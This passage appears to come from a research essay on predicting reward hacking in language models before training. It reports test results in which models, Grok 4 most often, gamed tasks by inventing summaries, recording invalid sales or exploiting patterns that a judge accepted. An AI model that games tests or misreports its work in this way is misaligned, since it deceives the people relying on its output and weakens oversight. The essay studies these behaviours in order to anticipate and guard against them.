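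Every model the researchers tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models least. In four pairs of models, the version trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length gamed between 32 and 170 percent more often than the version without that training. Instructions reduced gaming in some settings. When the researchers told models to skip any task they could not do, the rate of invented summaries fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok, which still invented them 7 percent of the time.

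Forecasters can use these figures as a starting point for predictions about newer models. They could register a prediction that the next model from a given company will record an invalid sale in at least 20 of 100 attempts. The test already defines the behavior, so scoring the prediction takes no judgment. The suite tests finished models, so the closest equivalent to a prediction made before a training run would be one about a model its developer has not yet trained.

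The suite can no longer show whether people would think of the exploits, because the paper describes all of them. Newer models may also have seen the descriptions in their training data, which could make them more or less likely to use the exploits. Each test counts only the exploit its designers built in, so a model that gamed the test some other way could be recorded as not gaming it.

A test of foresight would need new settings in the same style. Their authors would keep them private until the predictors had sealed their lists, and reviewers would record every kind of gaming they saw. Ideally, the authors would not plan the exploits, because a predictor who names a planned exploit may only have guessed what the author had in mind.

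### Cost, small numbers and stronger systems

Making the predictions takes little time. The Social Science Prediction Platform advertises surveys that take 5 or 10 minutes, and *Preregistering NLP Research* found that preregistration added little work to a project. Listing exploits takes longer, but ten people spending half an hour each would use only five working hours, and two matchers might need another day.

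Computing can cost far more. Each of Lyu and colleagues' six two-pattern runs took about two hours on a single processor, whereas Deng and colleagues' 325 runs took about 9,000 processor hours in total. A company that trains a very large model may reasonably refuse to train an unpatched copy just to score predictions, but sealing a list of predictions before a run it would do anyway requires no extra computing.

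In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Robin Hanson asked how anyone could get an unbiased estimate of the benefit of registering predictions, since people can't easily tell in advance which situations will produce the worst hindsight bias. A team could estimate it by registering predictions for every run over a year, then asking the predictors what probabilities they remember giving before opening the lists. The gap between the remembered and registered probabilities would show how much hindsight bias the records had corrected.

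A single project provides little evidence about foresight in general. If predictors anticipate 5 of 8 exploits, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share they would anticipate in similar projects runs from about 24 to 91 percent. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either way would take about 90 exploits, and many runs produce none. Lyu and colleagues observed exploitation in only 12 of their 36 main runs, though they had planted the patterns in 33. Several teams would have to use the same rules and pool their results, and even then the exploits from one team's runs would tend to resemble one another.

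Success with small models may not carry over to stronger ones. Lyu and colleagues trained only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and warn that larger models may find patterns outside the 14 their study could detect. Deng and colleagues' simulator did transfer from a 0.6-billion-parameter model to a 4-billion-parameter one, but both had the same two loopholes available. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues deliberately made their exploits easy enough for weaker models, and acknowledge that their tests may miss more complex exploits.

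Predictions can go out of date within a single run. In six of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the model later began to exploit a second pattern, which the judge accepted more often than the first. They had not designed their measurements of the untrained model to predict this. A team that trains for months could collect new lists of predicted exploits at fixed points, each based on the agent at that point. If predictors anticipate a smaller share of the exploits from one list to the next, the team has a reason to stop relying on the lists before an unlisted exploit does damage.
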